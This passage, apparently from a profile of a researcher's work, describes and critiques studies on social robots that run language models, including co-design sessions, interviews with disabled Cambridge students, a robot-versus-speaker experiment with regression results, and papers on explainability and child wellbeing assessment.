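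The robot's facial expressions suited its words in English and Swedish but seemed random in Swahili. Participants also worried that young people who learn indigenous languages such as Sámi and Nahuatl from digital sources may pick up an outdated version, because living languages keep changing.

During co-design, participants noticed values the developers had built in. One wanted to discuss feminism, anarchism and growing up queer in the Mormon church, and felt that the robot's guardrails were falsely presented as neutral. Three were reluctant to design the robot, particularly its race or gender, for fear of reinforcing stereotypes. Three participants, including one of the reluctant ones, chose a female face because they found it beautiful. Several imagined a dog, a cat's face or a "spirit animal" instead of a human.

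All nine participants had concerns about their data when they discussed the terms of service. Six still wanted the robot to collect it so that it could adapt to them, but participants generally thought the data should stay on the device, where the company couldn't access it. Two feared that companies would offer cheaper contracts to people who gave up their data. Markelius also asked whether the robot should be open about being a machine if this made it less human-like. Six put transparency first and two preferred human-likeness. This gives some support to the hype paper's advice to question human-like design, though one of the two who preferred human-likeness said the answer depends on whether the user wants a companion or a tool.

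Participants imagined very different roles for the robot, including a study tool, a personal assistant, a friend, a pet or child to protect, and a pretend relative. Five wanted the relationship to be somewhat reciprocal, and four did not. All of them thought the robot should react to mistreatment, mostly because of how abusing it might affect people. Three feared that such abuse would encourage sexist or sexually abusive behaviour. Others worried about becoming dependent on the robot or letting it do their thinking.

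### Limits of the study

Markelius acknowledges that nine people from one city cannot represent everyone such robots might affect, and she offers the method, not the results, for use elsewhere. The sessions took place in a laboratory, and the robot had no fixed purpose. She notes that a robot built for mental health coaching, for example, might have raised fewer concerns about mental health. Some participants also found abstract topics such as terms of service hard to discuss.

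A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group who talked to the same model without the robot. Markelius suggests that the robot's body may have intensified emotional reactions, because they appeared after only a few conversations, whereas the research on chatbots concerns longer use. But the reactions could equally have come from the model's words. She therefore states her conclusion, that embodiment perpetuates or escalates the hazards of LLMs, more firmly than her evidence supports. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, so the complaints about long-winded answers and poor performance in some languages may not apply to current ones. The concerns about data and dependence do not rely on a particular model.

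Markelius adds that co-design can blur who is responsible when a robot causes harm, and that it cannot replace regulation. She recommends that marginalised groups lead the design of such robots. They did not lead it in her own study, since she chose the robot, the design tool and the questions.

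## Doctoral research with disabled students at Cambridge, 2024–2026

In her doctoral research, Markelius asks disabled students whether they want a robot at all before she asks what it should be like. According to her CV, her doctorate runs until 2028 and is fully funded by a Cambridge Trust scholarship. Her supervisor, Hatice Gunes, is a professor of affective intelligence and robotics and associate director of the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, according to the University of Cambridge. Gunes leads the AFAR Lab, which develops AI systems and robots that recognise and respond to people's emotions and non-verbal behaviour. Its projects include robots that coach people on their wellbeing at work and robots that help assess children's mental wellbeing.

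Markelius also helps to run the Early Career Community at the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which organises research events for postgraduates. In March 2026 her home page listed her as chair of the community's committee, but in April the centre's page listed her as a committee member, so someone else may have taken over as chair. Both pages list her as student steward for Better Images of AI, a project that offers alternatives to the usual stock pictures of humanoid robots.

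It is less clear whether she still works for the consultancy EthicAI. In December 2025, her CV listed her work there as running from 2023 to the present. Her home page introduced her as a co-founder in May 2025 but no longer mentioned the firm in March 2026. The organisation Women in AI Ethics included her in its annual "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" list for 2024 and profiled her in its booklet *AI Ethics Profiles & Career Journeys* (2024).

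### What students wanted from a robot

The Equality Act 2010 gives disabled students at UK universities a right to reasonable adjustments, such as extra time in exams, but they often have to keep asking for them. For example, a disability adviser may agree that a student needs lecture recordings, and the department may still not provide them. Explaining one's needs and pressing for them is called self-advocacy, and it takes time and energy that other students can spend on their degrees.

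In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (2025), Markelius, Bailey and colleagues investigated whether robots could support mediation for disabled students at Cambridge. The number of students there who disclose a disability rose from 1,200 in 2010 to over 6,300 in 2024. In student survey data, satisfaction with the university's disability support was 93%. In a Disabled Students UK report, however, only 26% of disabled Cambridge students felt they had the support they needed, the lowest share of any university included. That figure is based on just 88 responses.

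Markelius and Julie Bailey contributed equally to the study and worked with Jenny Gibson and Gunes. Bailey and Gibson are from the Faculty of Education. In autumn 2024, the team held one-hour interviews with two disabled undergraduates, a disability adviser and a disability mentor. The adviser had over 20 years of experience and the mentor 30, and both disclosed a disability. The team looked for themes in the transcripts and used these themes to plan focus groups, in which students, student representatives and practitioners imagined what a robot might do and helped to design it.

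The study builds on the social model of disability, the view that barriers in society disable people. The medical model locates the problem in the person. A robot that trains an autistic student to make eye contact fits the medical model because it tries to correct the student, while one that helps the same student get lecture recordings deals with a barrier at the university. Markelius and colleagues write that a substantial amount of robotics research on disability still follows the medical model. The social model also shaped their method, as they asked the students what the problems were instead of starting with a problem and building a robot to solve it.

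Participants saw two main uses for a robot. The first was signposting, or directing a student to information such as a department's policy on recordings or the right person to contact. This can be hard to find at Cambridge, where the central disability service, the department and the college may all be involved. The second was acting as a sounding board, which helps a student think a problem through by asking questions, such as what they have already tried, without offering a solution. Participants also suggested a study companion, and the mentor wanted AI to send the emails in which students repeatedly explain their situation.

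Some students may find it helpful that a robot is not a person. The adviser said that other people are too unpredictable and judgemental for many of them. One student had long struggled to disclose a disability and thought telling a machine would have been much easier.

The participants doubted that a robot could understand them. The mentor asked how it would notice when a small gesture or word was the core of the conversation. Markelius and colleagues connect this to the "double empathy problem", the idea that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the fault is not only the autistic person's. A robot trained on non-autistic people's body language could misread autistic students, and one student wondered whether it would be rude to them. The other student first thought that a robot that reads expressions would be patronising, but then thought it might help, because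 they often did not notice when they were tired or hungry.

Participants also expected AI systems to reproduce existing prejudice against disabled people, which racism or homophobia can make worse. They wanted to know who owned the company behind the robot and where recordings of their conversations would go. The mentor thought a single mistake could destroy a student's trust. One student had wasted time learning tools that turned out not to help.

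Four interviews can identify concerns but not show how common they are. Under the social model of disability, one could also object that a robot helps students work around barriers the university should remove. One student was entitled to lecture recordings that the department never provided, despite reminders. A robot could write the next reminder, but the department could still ignore it. A university might even find it cheaper to provide a robot than to fix its procedures. Markelius and colleagues want robots to complement existing support, and their participants also wanted the institution to change.

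### Robot, speaker and laptop

In March 2025, Markelius tried out both roles with 31 disabled Cambridge students aged 19 to 56, most of them postgraduates. Markelius, Doğan and colleagues presented the results in *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) at a human-robot interaction conference in Edinburgh a year later. Unlike the participants in her design justice study, the students talked to the same language model with and without a robot.

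The robot was Pepper, a 120-centimetre humanoid that nods and gestures. The alternative was an Amazon Echo Dot, a small smart speaker. Both ran the same program, which combined a scripted opening and standard questions with replies from GPT-4. In a session of about an hour, each student did both tasks with the robot, the speaker and a laptop, in varying order. In the signposting task, they looked for information about lecture recordings by asking the robot or speaker, or by searching the web on the laptop. In the sounding-board task, they discussed a personal challenge with the robot or speaker, and answered the same questions in a mock self-referral form on the laptop.

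After each task, the students gave ratings on five-point scales. The team analysed these with a statistical model whose coefficients, written *b*, are differences in points on the scale. For the comparison between the robot and the speaker, one can write it as

*rating = a + b × R + (c₁D₁ + … + c₇D₇) + R × (d₁D₁ + … + d₇D₇) + u*

where *R* is 1 for the robot and 0 for the speaker, and each *D* is 1 if the student reported that type of disability and 0 if not. The *c* terms allow for groups that give higher or lower ratings in general, and *u* does the same for individual students. The *d* terms allow the gap between the devices to differ between groups. The table gives *b* for each comparison. The two values marked "about" follow from the paper's other coefficients and have no p-value.

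| Rating | Task | Robot minus speaker | Robot minus laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of disability | Sounding board | +1.16 (p = .002) | not asked |
| Understanding of disability | Signposting | +0.98 (p = .017) | not asked |
| Social energy required | Sounding board | −0.20 (p = .769) | 0.00 (p = .995) |
| Social energy required | Signposting | about −0.5 | +1.45 (p = .037) |
| Useful, clear information | Signposting | +0.93 (p = .094) | +0.55 (p = .324) |
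| Ease of the task | Sounding board | +0.29 (p = .568) | −0.71 (p = .159) |
| Ease of the task | Signposting | −0.33 (p = .551) | −0.61 (p = .276) |
| Privacy | Sounding board | +0.80 (p = .091) | +0.09 (p = .854) |
| Privacy | Signposting | about +0.5 | −0.41 (p = .368) |

The main finding is that the robot seemed to understand disability better than the speaker, by about one point. The estimate of 1.16 points is the gap for a student with none of the seven types of disability. Every participant had at least one, so 1.16 is not the average gap. For a student who is autistic and has no other disability, the estimated gap is 0.31 points (1.16 − 0.85) in the sounding-board task and zero in signposting. For a student with only a mobility difficulty, the estimated score is higher for the speaker in both tasks. The paper reports no significant reduction in the gap for the two largest groups, students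 with long-term mental health conditions and those with specific learning differences such as dyslexia, so the finding applies mainly to them.

Signposting with the robot took 1.45 points more social energy than searching on the laptop, which is unsurprising because a web search involves no conversation. The sounding-board task took about the same amount of energy on all three devices. Markelius and colleagues suggest that filling in a referral form also takes social effort, because students imagine how the person who reads it will react. Some students said in interviews after the session that the robot was less draining than the speaker, but their ratings showed no clear difference between the two.

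The robot did not significantly improve access to information or make the tasks easier. The estimates are too imprecise to show that it was as good as the laptop, and those for ease lean towards the laptop. Markelius and colleagues think a robot might be more useful for complicated procedures, which the experiment did not include.

Some students nevertheless had more confidence in the robot's answers. One did not mind the pauses because the robot was "thinking about the answer". The hype paper warns about this kind of anthropomorphism, which is risky when a language model may have invented the answer.

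In the abstract, Markelius and colleagues write that embodiment also significantly shaped perceptions of privacy, but the ratings do not support this. Students considered the speaker less private than the laptop for signposting, but ratings for the robot and the speaker did not differ significantly in the sounding-board task, and the paper reports no test comparing the two for signposting.

At the end of the session, the students rated the robot more sociable than the speaker (by 2.25 points) and more lifelike (by 1.44), but also more disturbing (by 1.21). According to the paper's text, the gap in disturbance was smaller for students with specific learning differences, but the figure given for them, 1.9 points, is larger.

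After the session, the students were also more apprehensive about using robots to help disabled students (p = .012) and less convinced that a robot would be useful to them personally (p = .034). Their views on whether such robots were a good idea, were intimidating or could improve outcomes did not change significantly. Markelius and colleagues think that direct experience made the robot's limitations and risks clearer. The robot's novelty did not make the students more enthusiastic, although 26 of the 31 had never interacted with a social robot before.

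Pepper spoke with its own expressive voice, while the speaker used the default synthetic voice of the computer that ran the program. This difference is a flaw in the comparison that the paper does not list among its limitations. One student called the speaker "really monotonous" and had trouble paying attention to it. The robot may have seemed more understanding because of its voice, not its body. Playing the same voice through both devices would show which it was.

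The results for particular disabilities are weaker still. Two participants reported a mobility difficulty and only one a neurological condition. The models contain about 250 coefficients, including those for the ratings at the end of the session. At the usual 5% threshold, about a dozen would seem significant even if nothing had any effect, and the paper describes no correction for this. The gap in understanding in the sounding-board task is less likely to be due to chance than the extra social energy in signposting, which only just passes the threshold.

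All the students attended one university with its own complicated support system. Markelius and colleagues argue that disabled students elsewhere have similar problems, but they describe the results as more exploratory than generalisable.

### Explanations, companions and child wellbeing

Markelius and Gunes also surveyed the wider field in a 2025 preprint, *Social Robotics and Large Language Models for Disability*. The interview study summarises what appears to be the same review. Most studies from the past decade used robots without language models, but agents based on them are becoming more common. Few projects yet combine robots with language models. One that does is a voice-controlled robot that feeds people with mobility impairments.

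In *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) argue that a robot that adapts to its user should also adapt any explanation of its actions to that user. The paper concerns robots that use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many purposes. It reports no experiment. Doğan and Markelius contributed equally to it.

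Such a robot might mistake an autistic person's way of looking at it for discomfort, move away and say it is giving them space because they seemed uncomfortable. The explanation sounds considerate, which makes the mistake harder to notice. A language model can also generate an explanation afterwards that is plausible but has little to do with how the system reached its decision.

Doğan and colleagues recommend that robots choose between speech, text, pictures and gestures according to the user. A child with a language disorder may need short sentences and pictures, for example, but pictures are no use to a blind person. They want users to help decide what a robot explains, when and in how much detail. Training a separate model for each user is often impractical, so developers could first adapt a model to groups with similar needs and then refine it as individuals provide more data. They also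 recommend smaller, carefully chosen datasets, collected with people who are underrepresented in large ones.

Starting with groups risks what one student in the interview study feared, that a robot would "think rigidly about your condition" and overlook the differences between people with the same diagnosis. The recommendations also deal more with the form of an explanation than with its truth, which Doğan and colleagues leave as an open problem. They acknowledge that better explanations cannot solve structural problems such as bias or the power of a few technology companies.

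In *Publications*, Markelius also lists a 2025 article on companion AI, "The Trust Paradox: How Companion AI Is Rewiring Human Connection and Social Cohesion", written with Chaves, Spencer and Kuiper and published in *The Paris Journal on AI & Digital Ethics*. Individual participants in her design justice study had raised a concern about dependence, which the article's subtitle extends to society as a whole.

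In the same year, she was, according to her CV, the main organiser of *Robot Learning Done Right*, a workshop on the responsible development of foundation models for robots. It was a collaboration with Google DeepMind at the Conference on Robot Learning in Seoul.

Her most recent paper, *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues, August 2026), is about how a robot could help to assess the wellbeing of 8- to 11-year-olds who have difficulty communicating. Markelius is one of ten authors, and Dogan and Yue Lou share first authorship. Clinicians and researchers often use questionnaires for such assessments, but these are hard for children who have fled their country and are still learning a new language, and for children with developmental language disorder, which affects about one in fourteen children at school entry.

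The team held online focus groups with 14 adults: two parents of children with the disorder, five professionals who support children of this age, and seven professionals with experience of forced migration. Participants discussed activities such as describing a picture, copying the robot's gestures and taking turns to sort cards. Only the forced-migration groups discussed another activity, in which the robot tells a story about several characters and asks the child which one is most like him or her. This lets children talk about themselves without answering direct questions.

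For children with the language disorder, participants emphasised help with communication and the presence of an adult. For children who had fled, they emphasised trust, culture and the experience of displacement. Dogan and colleagues recommend human oversight, limits on what the robot can say, and the involvement of the communities concerned.

No children took part, and for ethical reasons the team did not recruit parents with experience of forced migration, so the recommendations reflect what other adults consider acceptable. Unlike the robot in the work with students, which helps them get what they ask for, this one collects information about a child for adults to use. Earlier research found that children share sensitive personal information with humanoid robots. This could make a robot useful for assessment, but it also makes it more important that children understand who will learn what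 they say.
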